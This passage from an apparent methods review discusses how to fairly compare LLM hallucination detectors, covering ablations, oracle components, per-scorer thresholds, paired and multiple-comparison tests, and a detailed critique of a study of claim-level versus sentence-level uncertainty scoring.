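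*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* contains the data for such a test. Its decomposer, DAD, learned first from examples by a much larger model, then from rewards that partly depended on the verdicts of a verifier called MiniCheck. The paper also reports results for DAD paired with ClearCheck, a verifier not used in training. The table gives the average macro-F1 over six test settings for DAD and for the same Llama model before training.

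| Verifier | Untrained decomposer | DAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (used in training) | 69.2 | 71.7 | 2.6 |
| ClearCheck (not used in training) | 56.0 | 60.4 | 4.4 |

The interaction is 2.6 − 4.4 = −1.8 points. DAD's gain is smaller with MiniCheck, but it should be larger if DAD had mainly learned to suit MiniCheck. DAD scores highest with MiniCheck, which the paper takes as evidence that training for a specific verifier works best. But the untrained decomposer also scores 13 points higher with MiniCheck, so most of the difference comes from MiniCheck being the better verifier on these tests.

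The negative interaction isn't firm evidence of the opposite either, because it ranged from −12.5 to +5.4 points across the six settings. A better test would train a second decomposer with ClearCheck and run both decomposers with both verifiers. If decomposers adapt to their verifiers, the matching pairs should beat the mismatched ones.

Interactions can also make useful components look useless in a removal study. The same paper reports macro-F1 on one set of biographies for decomposers trained in different ways.

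| Training on examples | No verifier reward | Verifier reward | Gain from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 67.5 | 72.7 | 5.3 |
| Yes | 71.6 | 71.7 | 0.2 |

When the decomposer is trained with both examples and the verifier reward, removing the reward lowers the score by only 0.2 points, and removing the examples raises it by 1.0. Yet each kind of training adds more than four points when used alone. The decomposer appears to learn much the same thing from both, so either can replace the other. The full method adds a reward for well-formed claims and reaches 73.2.

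The number of combinations in a factorial experiment grows quickly. Lu and colleagues had nine verifier set-ups and two decomposition models, which would give 18 combinations if fully crossed. Storing intermediate results avoids much of the recomputation, since several scorers can use the same claims and several aggregation formulas can use the same scores. Some combinations don't exist, such as a claim graph for whole sentences. It is usually enough to cross only the components that are likely to interact and hold the rest fixed.

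### Supplying a perfect component

An oracle replaces the output of one step with the right answer, which shows how well the rest of the system could work without that step's mistakes. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) used this design in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* to study rumours on Twitter. Rumours are not model responses, but checking them involves similar steps: splitting a claim into sub-claims, checking each one against news articles and reaching a verdict on the whole claim.

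The paper's dataset has 399 complex claims and 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims. After each sub-claim, the prompt either repeated all the evidence for the whole claim or gave only the sentences marked for that sub-claim, which the paper calls aligned evidence. Each version ran with and without the annotators' labels.

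| Evidence | Macro-F1 without labels | Macro-F1 with perfect labels | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.006 |
| Aligned | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.078 |

The interaction is 0.078 − 0.006 = 0.072. With perfect labels, aligned evidence raises F1 by 0.040, but without labels it lowers F1 by 0.032. Testing only one of these conditions would give a misleading answer about aligned evidence. Judging the whole claim without splitting it gave an F1 of 0.564, so splitting helped most when both the evidence and the labels were right.

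Even with the oracle's perfect labels and hand-picked evidence, F1 reached only 0.627. A better sub-claim verifier wouldn't fix most of the remaining errors, which must come from elsewhere, such as the model's final judgment or inconsistencies between the labels for claims and sub-claims.

Akhter and colleagues then replaced the perfect labels with labels predicted by Qwen3-14B. F1 was 0.596 with aligned evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. They measured both drops in F1 from the best set-up, which had perfect labels and aligned evidence, so the drop of 0.193 for repeated evidence combines the effects of worse labels and worse evidence. The drop is 0.154 when the baseline is perfect labels with the same repeated evidence. Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the labels, because the predicted labels appear to cover only the test portion of the data, while the perfect-label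 results use all of it.

The paper also concludes that a verifier does less damage by answering "unverified" than by giving a wrong verdict. It compares Qwen3-14B, which answered "unverified" for 16 percent of sub-claims, with a graph neural network, which did so for 35 percent. But the two also differ in accuracy, and with aligned evidence the network's labels led to a slightly lower F1 (0.584, with a standard deviation of 0.120 over repeated runs). A cleaner test would start from the perfect labels and reverse a fixed share of them in one condition and change the same share to "unverified" in another, so that only the kind of error differs.

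### What must stay equal

An ablation isolates a component only if everything else stays the same. Several things are easy to overlook:

- Responses and labels. Every version should score the same responses with the same correctness labels. If the decomposition changes, the units change too, so the versions need a common target. One option is to give each sentence the lowest score among its claims and test all versions against sentence labels.
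- Samples. Consistency-based detectors should use the same stored samples. Bouchard and colleagues gained about 0.05 to 0.07 in AUROC when they compared claims with three sampled responses instead of one, so unequal numbers could create a difference larger than the one under study.
- Evidence. Detectors that check documents should search the same collection on the same date, unless retrieval is the component under test.
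- Backbone model. Versions should use the same language model at the same numerical precision. Oukelmoun and colleagues did this for their language-model methods, all of which used compressed 4-bit models.
- Training data. DAD's training with verifier rewards used responses from the dataset that also supplied four of its six test settings. With MiniCheck, its average gain was 4.4 points in those four settings, but it lost 1.1 points on average in the other two. The overall gain may therefore reflect familiar data more than better decomposition in general.
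- Tuning effort. Each version should get the same number of attempts at finding good prompts and settings. Suppose five variants are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary independently with a standard error of 0.01. The best of the five will look about 0.012 better than it really is, so researchers should choose it on separate data.
- Compute. Equal numbers of samples don't mean equal computing costs, as question-based scoring shows. A comparison at equal cost can give a different winner from one at equal sample size, and both are useful.

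### Why each scorer needs its own threshold

A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every scorer. The earlier example, where a borrowed threshold cut F1 from 0.63 to 0.40, comes from a larger test by Bouchard and colleagues. They tuned each threshold on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Correct sentences are the positive class, so accepting them raises F1.

In the table, the two entailment scorers use the question-based scorer's threshold, and the question-based scorer uses the first entailment scorer's threshold. The last column gives the approximate F1 from accepting every sentence, which is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of sentences that are correct.

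| Topic and scorer | Own threshold | Borrowed threshold | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: entailment by whole responses | 0.625 | 0.403 | 0.58 |
| Biographies: entailment by best match | 0.601 | 0.312 | 0.58 |
| Biographies: questions, cosine similarity | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.58 |
| Science and geography: entailment by whole responses | 0.699 | 0.392 | 0.70 |
| Science and geography: entailment by best match | 0.699 | 0.209 | 0.70 |
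| Science and geography: questions, cosine similarity | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.70 |

The entailment scorers lose the most F1 when used with a threshold chosen for another scorer, although the threshold doesn't change how they rank the sentences. Cosine similarities between short answers to the same question tend to be high, while entailment probabilities can be close to 0, so a threshold that suits the similarities probably rejects many correct sentences when applied to entailment. The low entailment threshold accepts nearly every sentence when applied to the similarities, which lowers F1 only slightly.

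Bouchard and colleagues also conclude that a threshold can move to a new subject with little loss if the scorer stays the same. The last column weakens this conclusion, because for science and geography even the scorers' own thresholds do no better than accepting every sentence. The best threshold for F1 therefore probably flags almost nothing, and such a threshold will seem to transfer well wherever most units are correct. The test would be more informative if it treated hallucinated sentences as the positive class or used balanced accuracy (the share of each class that the detector gets right, averaged over the classes).

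The HallDetect comparison also used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for every method. The whole-document baseline had high precision and low recall, so a lower threshold might have raised its F1 and narrowed the gap. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures how well scores rank examples, which requires no threshold. F1 comparisons should use a threshold tuned for each version on data separate from the test set.

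### Paired tests

A measured difference can also arise by chance from the choice of test examples. The standard error describes the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why two systems tested on the same questions need a paired analysis. If the standard errors of their average scores are SE_A and SE_B, and the scores on individual questions have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

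√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B).

Suppose two detectors are scored on the same questions, and each score has a standard error of 0.020. If we treat the scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.028. If their correlation is 0.5, the correct standard error is 0.020, which makes a difference of 0.045 significant at the 5 percent level instead of inconclusive. Using the same questions helps because an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of that effect cancels out of the difference.

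McNemar's test applies the same idea to yes-or-no verdicts and uses only the items on which the two detectors disagree. If only detector A is right on 60 items and only detector B is right on 40, the test statistic is (60 − 40)²/(60 + 40) = 4. The p-value, which is the probability of a value at least this large if the detectors were equally accurate, is about 4.6 percent.

The significance test should match the reported measure. When Akhter and colleagues compared a setup with repeated evidence and perfect labels with one that judged the whole claim, McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.023, but a test of macro-F1 gave 0.124. McNemar's test compares the number of correct verdicts, while macro-F1 gives the true and false classes equal weight, so a significant result on one doesn't establish a difference on the other.

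Comparing two set-ups requires a direct paired test of their scores, not a comparison of whether each differs significantly from a baseline. Aligned evidence with perfect labels had a significantly higher macro-F1 than the whole-claim baseline, while repeated evidence with perfect labels did not, but that alone doesn't prove that aligned evidence is better than repeated evidence. A claim about an interaction needs a test of the difference of differences.

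### Resampling whole responses

Claims from the same response aren't independent, because errors tend to cluster and a detector may miss a whole cluster. If each response has k claims and any two claims from the same response have a correlation of ρ, then N claims carry about as much information about an average as

N/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent claims. With 500 responses of 25 claims each and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8. The 12,500 claims then carry the information of about 2,155, and the standard error is 2.4 times as large as a simple calculation would suggest. Miller found a ratio of about 3 on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

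Extracting more claims from the same responses adds little information, whereas doubling the number of responses doubles it. Even with unlimited claims per response, 500 responses would carry the information of at most 500/0.2 = 2,500 independent claims.

A paired comparison depends on how strongly the differences between the detectors are correlated within a response, not on the correlation of their separate scores. If both detectors struggle with the same responses, most of the shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the differences had a correlation of only 0.02, the 12,500 claims would give as much information as about 8,450 independent claims. But if one detector is better on scientists and the other on athletes, the differences within a response will favor the same detector, and the correlation can stay high.

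AUROC isn't an average over single claims, so these formulas are only a rough guide to its uncertainty. A paired bootstrap avoids the problem:

1. Draw 500 responses at random from the 500 in the test set, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims of each.
2. Compute the AUROC of both detectors on this draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences as the confidence interval.

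If several models answered the same prompts, each draw should select prompts and keep all the responses to each, because responses to the same prompt are related in difficulty. The same method works for interactions, with four AUROCs per draw instead of two. It doesn't capture the variation from retraining a detector or drawing new samples, so the experimenter has to repeat those steps too.

### Correcting for many comparisons

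Testing more pairs makes a false discovery more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5 percent level produced at least one false difference in 19.2 percent of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2 percent.

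In real data from six language models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and 3 did afterwards. A second reasonable analysis confirmed only 2 of those 3. The third pair's p-value was 0.0034, just above the limit of 0.0033, so a ranking that depends on such a pair isn't secure.

An experiment with 18 combinations has 153 pairs, so the Bonferroni limit is about 0.0003. A bootstrap with 1,000 draws can't measure p-values that small. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never less sensitive. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported differences. *evalci* (2026)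 describes a Python library that applies either correction to every pair and can resample whole groups of related items.

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by choosing a few main comparisons before they see the results. They can still report the other combinations, but as suggestions for further tests.

### A protocol for comparing components

The following steps combine these safeguards. They assume that the question is whether splitting responses into claims improves detection.

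1. Write down the main comparison, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter. Here the comparison could be claims against sentences, with AUROC on sentence labels as the measure.
2. Generate all original and sampled responses once and store them. Divide the prompts into a tuning set and a test set, so that responses to one prompt never appear in both.
3. Label the sentences without looking at any detector's scores. Have people check a sample of the labels, including long and short responses.
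4. Choose the components to cross. Two decompositions, two scorers and two aggregation formulas give eight combinations, all using the same responses, samples and entailment model. The aggregation formula combines claim scores into sentence scores and leaves single-sentence scores unchanged, so only six of the eight differ.
5. Add simple baselines, such as response length and flagging everything, and an oracle with perfect claim verdicts. The oracle shows how much accuracy the aggregation would lose even if every claim verdict were right.
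6. Tune every combination on the tuning set with the same number of attempts. If the report will include F1, set a separate threshold for each.
7. Fix all settings and run each combination once on the test set. For components that involve training or random sampling, repeat the run with several random seeds.
8. Compute the planned differences and interactions with a paired bootstrap that resamples prompts, and apply Holm's correction.
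9. Repeat the main comparison with a second response model, a second dataset and a second grader. If the direction of the difference changes, report the conditions separately instead of relying on their average.
10. Publish the scores of every combination, including those that failed, together with the base rate, the number of units, the computing cost and the stored unit scores. Other researchers can then test a new aggregation formula without generating a single new response.

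## A controlled comparison of scoring methods for long answers

Bouchard and colleagues ran the closest published experiment to this protocol in their study of long answers, which is also the source of many formulas in earlier sections. They ran 28 unit scorers on the same responses, so differences between scorers of the same unit come mostly from the scorers themselves.

### What varied and what stayed fixed

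Five models wrote the responses: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each answered 500 FActScore prompts asking for a short biography and 400 prompts from a new dataset, FactScore-STEM-Geo, asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each of these four categories, Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. This rule excludes only 18 of the 118 elements, but it favours famous mountains over obscure ones.

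For each prompt, the model wrote one original response and ten sampled responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the claims, merged them for the graph, wrote the questions, and graded every unit against the subject's Wikipedia article. A single DeBERTa model made all the entailment comparisons.

The experiment varied the unit, the family of scorer, the agreement measure and the aggregation formula. It also included a low-compute baseline called verbalized confidence, in which the model rates each unit on a six-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

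The design isn't fully crossed, because graph scores exist only for claims, and matching claims with claims was left out because it took too much computation. The question-based scorers also used two questions per sentence but only one per claim, so they differ in more than the unit.

### Entailment and questions favour different units

The table gives the AUROC of the best scorer in each family. "Responses" means comparing a unit with whole sampled responses, and "match" means comparing it with the most similar sentence in each response. The last column gives the interaction, which is the gain from scoring claims instead of sentences with the response comparison, minus the same gain with questions.

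| Model | Claims: responses | Claims: graph | Claims: questions | Sentences: responses | Sentences: match | Sentences: questions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.678 | 0.632 | 0.678 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.694 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.695 | 0.620 | 0.690 | 0.146 |
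| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.100 |
| Llama 4 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.716 | 0.696 | 0.667 | 0.108 |
| **Science and geography** | | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.596 | 0.581 | 0.072 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.549 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.099 |
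| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0.593 | 0.109 |
| Llama 4 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.606 | 0.573 | 0.041 |

On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, scoring claims instead of sentences improves performance by 0.116 with the response comparison but reduces it by 0.024 with questions. The difference between these two effects, or the interaction, is 0.140. The interaction is positive in all ten rows and averages 0.10. An experimenter who tried only question-based scorers would have concluded that sentences were the better unit in seven of the ten rows.

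Some of the interaction may come from the unequal number of questions. Averaging over two questions makes a score less noisy, which helps the sentence scorers. A run with one question per sentence would show how much this helps. The rest of the interaction is probably because it is hard to write a good question for a very small claim, as in the example of Katherine Ryan's professions.

Graph scores have the highest AUROC for claims in eight rows, but their lead over the response comparison never exceeds 0.009. Part of this lead comes from selection, because each figure is the best in its family on the test data, and there were five graph scores to choose from but only three response comparisons. Taken alone, closeness centrality beat plain entailment by at most 0.01 on biographies and trailed it by about 0.01 on science and geography. The AUROCs have no confidence intervals, so differences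 this small are weak evidence for either method. Plain entailment is the better default because it needs about 20 fewer generations per response.

For sentences, the response comparison is best or tied for best in seven rows of the paper's table, and matching is best in three. The paper's text gives different counts.

Verbalized confidence did surprisingly well for a method that takes only one call per claim. On claims, it averaged 0.64 for biographies and 0.62 for science and geography, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 for the non-contradiction version of question-based scoring, which takes seven calls per claim.

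### Whether claims really beat sentences

Bouchard and colleagues conclude that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences. With the response comparison, AUROC is higher for claims in every row, by 0.075 on average. But the two AUROCs measure performance on different tasks, with different labels and base rates.

Scoring a detector on sentences instead of claims can raise or lower its AUROC, even if its verdicts on the claims stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 60 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, here 0.60 and 0.90, so it is 0.75. Suppose also that each sentence contains five claims, each independently correct with probability 0.8, and that a sentence is flagged if any of its claims is flagged. The detector then flags 80 percent of the false sentences and 41 percent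 of the correct ones, and its AUROC is 0.70. If errors clustered so strongly that every claim in a false sentence was false, the sentence AUROC would instead be 0.79.

Another difference is that Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims but kept all sentences. For Llama 4, this filter removed 26 percent of the biography claims, leaving about 7,970 of some 10,800, but only about 3 percent of the science and geography claims. Claims still had a higher AUROC than sentences on science and geography, by 0.046, so the filter can't be the main reason for their lead there. It may have contributed to their larger lead of 0.075 on biographies.

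The labels for sentences are also less reliable than those for claims. GPT-4o regraded 400 sentences and 400 claims from each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had marked half of each set correct and half incorrect. The two graders' kappa was 0.63 to 0.70 on sentences and 0.78 to 0.84 on claims. Sentences are harder to grade because they can mix supported and unsupported details.

These kappas allow a rough correction. Random labelling mistakes shrink the distance between AUROC and 0.5 by the factor a + b − 1 from the earlier discussion of labels. In a sample split evenly by one grader's verdicts, kappa equals this factor, provided that the other grader is always right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the corrected AUROCs are

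- claims: 0.5 + (0.794 − 0.5)/0.84 = 0.85
- sentences: 0.5 + (0.678 − 0.5)/0.63 = 0.78

The lead for claims falls from 0.116 to about 0.07. With the same calculation, claims stay ahead for all four models on both datasets, by 0.03 to 0.12. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so this calculation probably corrects too much, and the mistakes may not be random. Still, the results suggest that noisy sentence labels explain only part of the lead.

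The interaction is more reliable than the overall advantage of claims. Both kinds of scorer are tested on the same labels and base rates at each unit size, so subtracting one gain from the other cancels much of the distortion. In the example above, correcting for noisy labels raises the interaction from 0.14 to about 0.17.

Bouchard and colleagues don't report a test of both methods on the same sentence labels. Such a test would need one extra step to match claims to sentences, because their claim extractor returns one list for the whole response without recording which sentence each claim came from.

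### Scores for whole responses

Correlations at the response level look like a fairer test, since every method scores the same responses. Bouchard and colleagues average the unit scores into a response score and the unit labels into a response grade, then correlate the two. But they don't specify whether the grades used to evaluate sentence scorers come from sentence labels or claim labels.

Both possibilities favour claim scorers. If each method is tested against labels for its own units, a response with five sentences can have only six different grades, while one with 25 claims can have 26. The coarser grade is noisier and harder to predict. If all methods are tested against claim labels, only the claim scorers are tested on the units they scored. The correlations therefore don't show which unit is better. Comparisons among claim scorers avoid this problem because they all use the same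 grade.

The table shows averages over the five models. The last two rows are baselines that compare whole responses with each other, without splitting them.

| Scorer | Unit AUROC, biographies | Unit AUROC, science and geography | Response correlation, biographies | Response correlation, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims: entailment by responses | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
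| Claims: non-contradiction by responses | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Claims: closeness centrality | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Claims: questions, non-contradiction | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Sentences: entailment by responses | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Sentences: questions, cosine similarity | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Whole responses: BERTScore | – | – | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Whole responses: non-contradiction | – | – | 0.36 | 0.36 |

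The ranking changes between datasets. On biographies, entailment and closeness best predict the quality of a response. On science and geography, the question-based scorer is the best of these scorers, although it is the worst at picking out false claims. On biographies, BERTScore on whole responses beats both sentence scorers in the table, but it is useless on the science and geography dataset.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest that noisier unit scores may compound when averaged. But averaging normally cancels independent noise, so for this explanation to hold, many claims in a response would have to share errors.

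Entailment, unlike non-contradiction, penalises true details that the sampled responses omit, which may be one source of shared error. This penalty may be larger for subjects that offer more true things to write about, such as a well-documented mountain. That would fit non-contradiction's lead over entailment on science and geography and its deficit on biographies. But for four of the five models, the sampled responses were less varied overall on this dataset, with fewer distinct claims per original claim than on biographies. The explanation therefore requires large differences between subjects, which the published averages don't show.

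The aggregation formula also affected the correlations. Using the minimum instead of the mean lowered them by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The geometric mean and the rank-weighted mean beat the plain mean in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scorer. As noted earlier, a grade that is itself a mean favours aggregation by the mean.

### What filtering removes

Discarding half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 0.72 to about 0.90, but more than half of the discarded claims were true. Out of every 100 claims, 72 are correct. The filter keeps 50, of which about 45 are correct, so it removes about 23 of the 28 false claims and 27 of the 72 correct ones.

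Filtering raised accuracy for all five models on both datasets. The response comparison generally helped most, graph scores helped nearly as much, and question-based scores helped less. The smaller gains from question-based scores fit their low claim-level AUROCs, because filtering depends on ranking individual claims. A scorer can predict a response's overall quality and still be poor at identifying which claims to delete. The other two families had nearly equal claim-level AUROCs, with graph scores usually slightly ahead.

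### Calibration and the number of samples

Few of the scores can be used directly as probabilities. When scoring claims, plain entailment had an expected calibration error of 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography.

The Brier score is a stricter test, because it can be compared with the result of giving every claim the same score. If a share p of the claims is correct, giving every claim the score p produces a Brier score of p(1 − p). On science and geography, this constant would score between 0.19 and 0.22, depending on the model. Entailment scored between 0.22 and 0.24, so it was no better than the constant for any model and usually worse. On biographies, it beat the constant for four of the five models. The entailment scores help rank claims, but someone who needs probabilities must first recalibrate them on labelled examples.

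A scoring method can also have a low calibration error without being informative. For sentences, the exact-match version of question-based scoring had the lowest error in eight of the ten combinations of model and dataset. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its error was 0.10, but its Brier score was 0.25, the same as a constant score would get. The error was low because the method's average score happened to be close to the share of correct sentences. On claims, a much larger share of which were correct, the same method's error rose to 0.42.

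The calibration error of 0.61 for non-contradiction on claims in Llama 4's biographies looks like a mistake. The error is 0.16 to 0.27 for the other models' biographies, and 0.23 for Llama 4 on science and geography. Since 69 percent of the claims in Llama 4's biographies are correct, an error of 0.61 requires most scores to be near 0, but non-contradiction scores are usually near 1.

More samples improve the ranking, but beyond five sampled responses, additional ones typically raised AUROC by less than 0.01. Using five instead of ten would halve the number of entailment comparisons with little loss of accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues tested the effect of sample count on the response comparison and on matching, but not on graph or question-based scores.

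### How well the checks support the labels

Two of the researchers checked the claim extractor by hand on 15 responses, made up of three biographies and three responses from each category of the other dataset. Of the 410 extracted claims, 409 were faithful to the response and 397 made sense on their own. The extractor missed only three claims. It seems accurate, although 15 responses are a small sample and the researchers were checking their own system.

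The check didn't cover repetition among the extracted claims. The worked example in the extraction prompt turns one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into several overlapping claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had held a different position, all three would be false. An extractor that follows this example will count some errors more times than others, giving them more weight in both the AUROC and the response grade.

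GPT-4o regraded the answers to address the risk that Gemini 2.5 Flash favours its own. The two graders agreed about as often on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses as on GPT-4o's, which is some evidence against a strong preference. But both graders are language models and may make the same mistakes. Bouchard and colleagues also did not measure whether the ranking of the scorers stays the same under GPT-4o's labels.

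The grading rule could also inflate the AUROC of entailment scoring. The grader is instructed to reject any claim that goes beyond the Wikipedia article, even if it is true. Entailment gives low scores to details that the sampled responses leave out, and Wikipedia may well leave out the same minor details. The scorer and the grader would then both mark down the same true claims.

The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Entailment beat non-contradiction by 0.08 on biographies and by 0.05 on science and geography, where the articles are long and omit less. To measure the effect, people would have to label a sample of the unsupported claims as false or merely missing from Wikipedia.

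### What the experiment leaves untested

The experiment kept several components fixed, so it can't show whether the results depend on them. The most important is the entailment model, because most of the leading scorers rely on it. *AGSC* (2026), which introduces another uncertainty method for long answers, uses the newer DeBERTa-v3-large on biographies, but it compares different methods, so it doesn't show how a newer entailment model would change this ranking.

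The sampling temperature was also fixed, but the paper doesn't give its value. The documentation of the released software, CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.longtext.LongTextUQ*, lists a default of 1.0. A lower temperature would make the samples more alike and could weaken every method that relies on disagreement among them.

The study did not test comparing claims with their best match. For sentences, matching was worse than the response comparison on biographies and about equal to it on science and geography. Matching might do better with claims because it suits texts of similar length, but the sentence results can't show whether it does. Factoids, which are larger than claims and smaller than sentences, are also untested. They might suit question-based scoring better than claims or sentences do.

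No unit scorer used token probabilities or activations. Only one baseline did, scoring each whole response by its average token probability. On biographies, its correlation with the response grade was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but close to 0 for both Gemini models. Token probabilities can therefore be informative for some models and not others, but this baseline doesn't test how well they would locate a false claim within a response.

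The choice of subjects also limits the results. Models are likely to be more accurate about subjects with long Wikipedia articles, and hallucinations about obscure subjects may be more common and of a different kind.

### Later evidence

The closest thing to a replication comes from an overlapping team. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) asked four of the same models for facts about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. The responses contained about 32 claims each. Entailment by whole responses, which they call degree centrality, had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72. It beat the other five graph scores in three of the eight combinations of model and topic, and tied with the best of them in the rest.

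This result supports choosing plain entailment over a more complex graph score. Jiang and colleagues found a larger advantage for closeness with other models and yes-or-no entailment verdicts. The AUROCs are also close to those for science and geography, which suggests that the 0.79 on some biographies is unusually high. But the new experiment kept the same extractor, grader and type of entailment model, so it would repeat any bias they introduced. It also scored only claims, so it doesn't test whether scoring claims works better than scoring sentences.

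Chauhan and colleagues added P(True), a gray-box scorer for single claims. They asked the model whether a claim was true and used the probability of the answer "True" as the score. Its AUROC was 0.56 to 0.70, below that of entailment in every combination. Training a classifier to combine P(True), verbalized confidence and the graph scores raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.04 over the best single scorer. It also reduced calibration error to 0.06 or less, which shows that labelled examples can correct much of the poor calibration.

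*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) provides independent evidence on the size of units. It tested more than 50 models on tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, so that a program could label every part of the answer without a grader. The confidence scores, which came mainly from token probabilities, often failed to separate correct from incorrect units at the finest level, such as a single matrix entry, even when they could still rank whole lines.

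Finer units therefore aren't always easier to rank. This is compatible with the results for claims, because calculating a matrix entry is a different task from recalling a fact, and token probabilities are a different signal from agreement between samples. But it is a reason to test the advantage of claims on other tasks and detectors before assuming it holds there.

Bouchard and colleagues report only the AUROC pooled across responses, which can be higher simply because a scorer distinguishes difficult subjects from easy ones. Amit and colleagues also measure AUROC within single responses. The pooling may partly explain why biographies look easier. Entailment's correlation with overall response quality was 0.67 for biographies but 0.27 for science and geography responses, and predicting overall quality also raises the pooled AUROC for claims. Someone who wants to find the false claim in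 a particular biography needs the AUROC within responses, which could be considerably lower than the pooled 0.79.

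## Shared benchmarks for detectors with different access to the model

The unit scorers in the study of long answers used only text, so that study can't show whether token probabilities or activations would have worked better. A fair comparison tests every kind of detector on the same responses, recorded in enough detail for all of them to run. OpenHalDet, which Li and colleagues released in June 2026, stores such records for 17 datasets and runs 16 detectors on them.

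### One set of stored responses

For each prompt, the model under test writes one original response and five sampled responses. OpenHalDet saves their texts, token probabilities and hidden states. Each detector then uses only the saved data that its access level allows. No detector gets easier prompts or more favorable samples than another, and adding a detector doesn't require new responses.

Eight of the datasets contain questions, and the other nine cover retrieved documents, news summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and multilingual reading. The four main models are Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o mini labels each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. These labels cover whole responses, so the benchmark can't be used to compare ways of splitting a response into units or combining the units' scores.

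### How a hidden-state probe works

Most of the white-box detectors in OpenHalDet are probes. A simple probe works as follows:

1. Run the language model over the prompt and response, and save the hidden state of each response token at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, each hidden state is a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. Average these lists into a single list, h, or keep only the last token's.
3. Collect many responses with correctness labels, where y is 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. Compute p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
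4. Adjust the weights w and the constant b to make −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible on average. This pushes p towards 1 for hallucinated responses and towards 0 for correct ones.
5. Keep the weights fixed and use p as the risk score for new responses.

A probe's performance depends on which layer it reads. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe on single layers of Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC on HaluBench rose from 0.74 at 20 percent of the model's depth to 0.90 at 85 percent.

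Benchmarks can also use the same name for different probes. The original SAPLMA probe has three hidden layers, but the version in OpenHalDet has two, and the version in PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's benchmark study, has none.

### More access doesn't guarantee better detection

On Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.665 for gray-box detectors, 0.661 for black-box and 0.659 for white-box. Individual white-box detectors ranged from 0.567 to 0.755, so the choice of detector mattered far more than the level of access. The ranking also depends on which detectors are included, since leaving out verbalized confidence, the weakest black-box method, would raise the black-box average to 0.688, the highest of the three.

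| AUROC over all datasets | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box average | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.606 | 0.618 |
| Gray-box average | 0.678 | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.652 |
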